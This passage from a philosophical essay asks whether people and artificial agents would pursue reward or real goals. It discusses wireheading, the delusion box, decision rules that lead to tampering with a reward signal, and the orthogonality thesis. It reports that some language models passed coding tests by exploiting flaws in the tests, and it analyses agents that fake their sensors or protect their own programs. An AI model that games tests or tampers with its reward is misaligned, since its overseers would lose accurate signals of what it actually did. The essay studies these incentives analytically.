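These results seem compatible with the experience machine surveys, in which most people preferred a real life to an equally happy simulated one. The happy lives in these results are presumably real, not simulated. People can want happiness more than a successful career and still not want to be deceived about whether they have friends.

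What people want also varies between societies. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* reports large differences in how happy people would ideally like to be. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) In many societies happiness is not among the top values, and people don't want as much of it as possible. We would expect this if culture shapes people's ideals. But people who want less happiness don't necessarily want meaningful effort, since they might be content with moderate happiness and also want peace and quiet.

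The desire for social approval may also affect people's answers. Celniker, Gregory and colleagues (2022), in *The Moralization of Effort*, ran eight studies with 5,502 participants and found that people admire those who exert themselves, even when the extra effort produces nothing of value. A respondent who wants to look good might therefore claim to want a more strenuous life than she does. If so, the popularity of happiness in these surveys is even more striking. But wanting to be happy may also be the socially approved answer in Britain and America.

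Another difficulty is that people's reports of meaning and happiness overlap. In *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, Oishi and Cha (2026) studied samples of 158 and 435 people to find the emotions that best characterise a happy life and a meaningful one. Hope and passion characterised a meaningful life in both samples, but in the larger sample, enjoyment and a relative lack of unhappiness did too. Someone who says her life is meaningful is partly saying that she enjoys it, so her answer doesn't show whether she values the meaning or the enjoyment more.

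### Which explanation fits best

The evidence favours training by reward, at least as an explanation of why people choose effort. People who were randomly assigned different rewards later made different choices, but the effect was small and the results were uneven. Rewards probably build on existing tendencies. The animal studies suggest that many species are born with some interest in exploring and in making things happen, even though cats and dogs mostly prefer food they don't have to work for.

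Culture is harder to separate from reward, because admiration is a reward too. In Celniker's studies, people paid others more for working harder even when the work produced nothing extra. A child in a society like this would learn from experience that effort brings rewards, and would also hear adults say that effort is good. Perhaps children are born curious, and adults direct that curiosity towards science or chess or prayer. This is plausible, but testing it would require following children for many years.

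None of these studies isolates reasoning as a cause. Wang's speech to the children included a reason for trying hard, that effort helps you get better at things, but every child heard it, so the study can't show whether it had an effect. The speech did not present anything as worth doing for its own sake.

A better test would give one group of adults a strong argument for that claim, perhaps Nozick's, and give another group an equally well-written text with no argument. Nobody would pay or praise either group for its answers. A few months later, the researchers would offer everyone a choice between a pleasant afternoon and a demanding project they could see was worthwhile. If the group that had read the argument chose the project more often, reasoning would have had some effect on what they wanted. They might still have chosen it because of something they already cared about, so the researchers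 would also need to ask them why.

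## Whether artificial agents would choose reward or goals

People usually want several things at once, which makes it hard to tell from their choices what they want for its own sake. Artificial agents are easier to study, at least on paper. A theorist can give an agent a single end, write down the rule by which it chooses, and calculate what it would do if someone offered it a shortcut. (To say that such an agent "wants" something is only to say that its rule favours it. Nothing in the mathematics requires it to feel anything.)

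### The Lebowski theorem

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach joked on Twitter that no superintelligent AI would bother with a task harder than hacking its own reward function. He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the contented idler in the film *The Big Lebowski*. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a post on Jason Kottke's blog, presents the joke as a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had imagined an AI that turns the whole universe into paperclips because its goal is to make as many as possible. Bach's AI would see how much work this was and hack its reward function until it stopped caring about paperclips. The post also quotes a 1971 novel by Stanisław Lem, in which clever computers compare the effort of doing a job with the effort of getting out of it, and some play stupid so that people will leave them in peace.

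The theorem assumes that the AI's goal is its reward. If the AI has a different goal, hacking the reward isn't a shortcut to it. A woman who wants to be rich doesn't become richer by changing the number printed on her bank statement. Likewise, an AI that wants paperclips would have little reason to make a counter read "one trillion" while the factory stood idle.

The joke also conflates two kinds of hacking. The AI could falsify the signal that measures how well it is doing, or it could rewrite its goal so that something easier would satisfy it. Both would appeal to an agent that cared only about getting a high score, but not to one that cared about paperclips.

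### Two decision rules

Researchers call this kind of tampering *wireheading*, after the rats that pressed levers to stimulate their own brains. Suppose a machine can either do its task or tamper with the signal that is supposed to measure its success:

| | Signal | Real achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Tampering | 1 | 0 |

What it should do depends on its decision rule. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, set out two. An agent that maximises its signal takes the action with the highest value of

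*V*(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × P(*r* | *s*) × *r*

Here *a* is an action, *s* is a state of the world that it might lead to, and *r* is a signal that the agent might receive. P(*s* | *a*) is how probable the agent thinks the state is if it takes the action, and P(*r* | *s*) is how probable it thinks the signal is in that state. The Σ tells the agent to multiply these numbers together for every combination of state and signal, and then add up the results. *V*(*a*) is therefore the signal that it expects on average. (This is the rule for a single choice. An agent with a longer future would add up the signals it expects at each later step.)

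An agent with a utility function over states of the world takes the action with the highest value of

*U*(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × *u*(*s*)

The new symbol, *u*(*s*), measures how good the state is according to the agent's present utility function. The Σ now adds up the results for every state, and the signal *r* no longer appears.

If both actions are certain to work, the signal-maximiser expects 0.8 from the task and 1 from tampering, so it tampers. If the other agent's utility function measures real achievement, it scores the task at 0.8 and tampering at 0, so it does the task. Tampering might change this agent so that it would later be delighted with its fake score, but it would still choose the task, because it ranks its options by the utility function it has when it chooses.

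Bach's word "harder" matters less than it seems. Suppose tampering works only 70% of the time and otherwise gives no signal. The signal-maximiser then expects 0.7 from tampering, which is less than it expects from its task, so even this agent does the task. But an agent that wants the achievement would not tamper however easy it became.

Both agents are instrumentally rational, because each takes the best means to its end. They also agree about what each action would do, as Stock and Yudkowsky agreed about the pill. The calculation shows what follows from having either end, but not which end is worth having. People will admire the agent that tampers if they already think that only the signal matters, but will say it has wasted its time if they think the work matters.

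Everitt and Hutter compare the two agents to people deciding whether to enter Nozick's experience machine, and say that the signal-maximiser would enter and the other agent wouldn't. This is right if the other agent values achievement. But a utility function could also score states of the world by how much pleasure they contain, and an agent with that function might enter the machine even if it understood what was real.

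### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. They imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and its surroundings. The agent can program the box to change what it observes, including any reward.

They considered four agents. One wants reward, and sets the box to deliver the maximum for ever once it is fairly confident that the box exists. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the box existing, and let 0.8 be the average reward it could get without using the box. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Not using it is worth at most 0.8*p* + (1 − *p*), which assumes that the agent would get a perfect reward in a world without a box. So the agent will use the box if *p* is above 5/6, or about 83%, and perhaps at a lower probability.

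Another agent wants to reach a goal, but Ring and Orseau define that goal in terms of what the agent observes, so it is less like Yudkowsky's side of the argument than it sounds. If the goal is to see a winning position on a chessboard, the box can show it one, usually faster than the agent could win a game. A third agent wants to predict its observations correctly, so it programs the box to show it something monotonous.

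Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a good reason to leave the box alone. It looks for observations it could not have predicted, because these rule out more of the ways the world might be, and it can learn nothing from a box that shows only what the agent chose to see. Of the four agents, it is the closest to the scientist who refuses the pill, and its reason is much the same. Ring and Orseau argue the point for an idealised version of the agent, and expect similar behaviour from a version that is still learning. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems.

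Ring and Orseau also cast doubt on the picture of the AI as an idler. If the agent's surroundings can alter or delete its program, a reward-seeker that has found the box still has something to lose, because the reward keeps coming only while the program survives. In one simplified case, they argue that its best strategy is exactly the same as that of an agent that wants only to survive, so it might spend very little time idle.

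### Wanting something about the world

The goal-seeking agent used the box because its goal was about its own observations. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that an agent should instead use its observations and actions to build a model of the world, and apply its utility function to that model. He uses his dogs as an example. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he is content because he cares about the dogs and not about seeing them. When he watches a film, he sees things that aren't happening, but he doesn't revise his beliefs about the dogs.

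In rough outline, one of his examples has a hidden switch that keeps its position for four steps and then resets at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly guesses the switch's next position, and it can overwrite what it sees. If it leaves its view alone, it is always right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875. If it always overwrites its view, it can only guess, and averages 0.5. The agent therefore keeps watching the switch, because deceiving itself would lower its score.

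Hibbard gives two examples but no general proof, and he notes an exception. In a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned how the world worked could stop observing it and lose nothing. The agent's designers also have to specify its goals before it has any model of the world, and that specification may not match the model it later learns.

Everitt and Hutter prove more generally that an agent has no incentive to deceive itself if its utility depends only on what they call the inner state, which is everything in the state of the world except the agent's distortion of its own signal. Two states that differ only in the distortion then have the same utility, so the agent can add their probabilities together, and the distortion disappears from the sum. A chess-playing agent of this kind gives a lost game the same low score whether or not its sensor reports a win.

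The theorem does not rule out all self-deception, because an agent with no incentive to deceive itself might still do so by accident, or when it would lose nothing by it. With Hibbard's switch, the agent has a positive reason to avoid deceiving itself. The condition about the inner state is also essential. "My sensor reads 1" describes a state of the world too, and Everitt and Hutter show that an agent whose utility function rewards that state will tamper like any signal-maximiser. The agent therefore has to care about the part of the world that the signal is supposed to measure.

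### Whether the agent would change its end

An agent that won't fake its signal might still rewrite its goal, which is the other half of Bach's joke. Hibbard proves that, under certain assumptions, it won't. The agent judges a new utility function by its current one, and a future self that wants something else will generally do less for what the agent wants now. In a 2013 note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the same reason for not taking methamphetamine. He values his health and his wife, and he expects that he would stop valuing them if he became an addict.

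Helen, the pleasure-seeker who takes up pottery, gives herself a new end because it serves her old one. She seems to be a counterexample to Hibbard's proof, but the proof doesn't apply when having an end produces benefits of its own. Hibbard assumes that the agent's surroundings can't read its program, so a goal can affect the world only through what the agent does. This isn't true of people. Helen enjoys her pots more because she cares about them, and a friend may treat her better on noticing that she is loyal. Benefits like these can give an agent a good reason to acquire a new end.

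### Learning what to want from reward

The agents discussed so far know their own utility functions. An agent could instead start out unsure what is worth achieving and treat reward as evidence about it. Everitt and Hutter show how this compromise can go wrong.

A hypothetical chess-playing agent is trying to work out whether losing is bad or good. It can keep the game level or lose, and it can also set its sensor to give any reading.

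| Hypothesis | Probability | Value of a level game | Value of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Given its current beliefs, the expected value of losing is (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3, so the agent ought to keep the game level. But it could also lose on purpose and make its sensor report a reward of 1. Only the hypothesis that losing is good predicts that reward after a loss, so the agent can foresee that it will become certain that losing is good, and that by this standard it will have done perfectly. It therefore throws the game and comes to believe evidence about what is worth wanting that it manufactured itself.

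Everitt and Hutter propose to forbid any action if the rewards the agent expects to see afterwards differ from those its beliefs about value predict. They compare this to looking for milk in the fridge. Seeing milk there should change your belief about whether you have any, but deciding to look shouldn't, and neither should holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes. They prove, for a single choice only, that an agent under this restriction has no incentive to bias its evidence. They leave open how to give it suitable initial beliefs. In a small computer simulation, an ordinary reward-seeker always chose to fake the highest reward, while under most settings the restriction left the agent only honest options.

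The chess player's mistake should worry anyone who agrees with Millgram that pleasure is evidence of what is desirable. A person who learns her ends from what she enjoys could use a very efficient method, such as Stock's pill, to make herself enjoy something easy, and then conclude that it had mattered all along.

### Reward is not pleasure

In machine learning, a reward signal is a number that a training procedure uses to adjust a system, whereas pleasure is a feeling. A chess program can receive a 1 for every win without feeling anything, so an agent that tampers with its reward signal is not a hedonist in any ordinary sense. Even if every intelligent machine tampered with its signal, that would not be evidence that pleasure is the only thing worth having.

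A system trained with reward doesn't necessarily want reward. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay on learning systems that plan ahead, describes such a system as an agent with desires and a simple-minded demon that edits them. When something turns out to be more rewarding than the agent expected, the demon makes whatever the agent was thinking about more desirable. The agent will often have been thinking about food or a friend, and only sometimes about the reward itself. Once the agent's desires predict its rewards correctly, the demon stops editing, so a child who already wants sweets can later learn that they cause certain signals in her brain without coming to want the signals.

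In Silverstein's psychology, too, happiness shapes what people desire without being the thing they desire. The essay also allows for mixed cases. An agent may have a weak drive to wirehead, wanting more reward other things being equal, or a strong one, wanting nothing else. If wanting to feel good counts as such a drive, nearly everyone has the weak version and almost nobody has the strong one. The essay's argument is about how learning might work, and the essay doesn't test it on actual systems.

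Real AI systems sometimes pursue a score at the expense of the task. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* mentions programs that learned to collect points in video games in ways their designers didn't intend, such as moving in circles indefinitely. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside testers reported similar behaviour in language models. Some models passed coding tests by exploiting flaws in the tests instead of solving the problem, and some discussed the scoring in their written reasoning.

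These reports show that training can produce systems that score well without doing the intended work, but they don't show whether any of these systems pursues reward itself. A model might exploit a test because its goal is the reward, because its goal is for the test to pass, or because similar tricks succeeded during training and it has no further aim. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to put models in unfamiliar situations where passing the test and getting the reward required different actions. Even a clear case of reward-seeking in one model would be far from establishing Bach's claim about every superintelligent AI.

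### Whether a machine could reason its way to a better end

Suppose we build an agent that wants only a high reward signal, and it becomes far more intelligent than we are. It might then work out that discovery is worth more than the signal and change its mind.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the *orthogonality thesis*. A brilliant AI could therefore want only to count the grains of sand on a particular beach. He allows a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

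Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to instrumental rationality. He takes no position on whether Parfit's man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays is irrational, and says only that such a man could be very intelligent. His thesis therefore doesn't depend on Hume's view that reason cannot choose final ends. A fully rational agent might have to prefer discovery, but on Bostrom's view an agent could be extremely good at getting what it wants without being fully rational in that sense.

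The thesis is also about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the claim that most combinations of intelligence and motivation are possible from the claim that all of them are about equally likely. Bostrom's argument supports the first, weaker claim. If that claim is true, most intelligent machines made in the ways people are likely to make them could still come to care about finding things out.

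Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that people who fear superintelligent AI use "intelligence" in two senses. They mean general intelligence, which matches or exceeds ours in every important respect, when they say such an AI would escape human control, but only skill at reaching goals when they say it could have any goal. People can ask whether their goals are sensible, so an AI with general intelligence should be able to ask this too. Müller and Cannon imagine an AI whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who warn about superintelligent AI readily suppose it would think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that it should reconsider its goal.

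In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) argues that an AI could certainly think about its goal but would rarely have a reason to change it. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard to compare the two, and its standard is still the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

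A paperclip-making AI might change its final goal under threat. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that can read the paperclip-maker's program. The more powerful AI offers to maintain a heap of paperclips the size of a mountain if the paperclip-maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the paperclip-maker refuses. The paperclip-maker calculates that accepting will lead to more paperclips, so it gives up its goal. Bostrom gives an exception that involves no threat, an agent with a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that is moved by compassion. Such an agent could reason its way to a new final goal, but only because someone had already given it a goal that required one.

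The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent AI built to make paperclips couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had never been simply to make paperclips. It must have been to make paperclips *until* it found something worthier. Fehige similarly claims that a man who comes to love research by picturing it vividly had never cared only for pleasure. Both claims have the same weakness, because no change of goal could count as evidence against them. Häggström concedes that his reply is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

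He also says that his view would be wrong only if there were objective moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and learning them would make it act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but doesn't claim to have ruled this out.

Dung thinks that even this concession goes too far. A superintelligence might answer questions about what it ought to do better than any human, and write excellent papers on ethics, without caring about the answers. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must have some motivation to do it, but Dung points out that this is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone without hesitation, these philosophers can deny that its judgement was sincere, but their view doesn't imply that its intelligence would have stopped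 it.

The choice about Stock's pill isn't a moral one, but a machine making it could have the same gap between judgement and motive. It could defend Yudkowsky's view better than he did, find no flaw in the defence, and still go on maximising its reward signal.

Argument may have more influence on people than on artificial agents. Häggström suggests that humans lack a clear view of their final goals, if they have any, and that this is why they try different ways of living until one suits them. Arpaly's David, who thought he wanted only to be rich, could have learned something by thinking about what he wanted, whereas an agent that has a single goal and knows it perfectly could not.

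Dung leaves open one way the orthogonality thesis could be false. Programmers can now train a system to be very good at maximising almost any reward they specify, such as the score in a video game, but nobody knows whether any reward could produce the wide-ranging abilities of a superintelligence. Peter Railton, who devised the sophisticated hedonist, has suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Perhaps a system can't become good at science in general unless it comes to want knowledge for its own sake. Every superintelligent machine would then have some reason to refuse the pill, but it would have acquired that reason through training, not argument.
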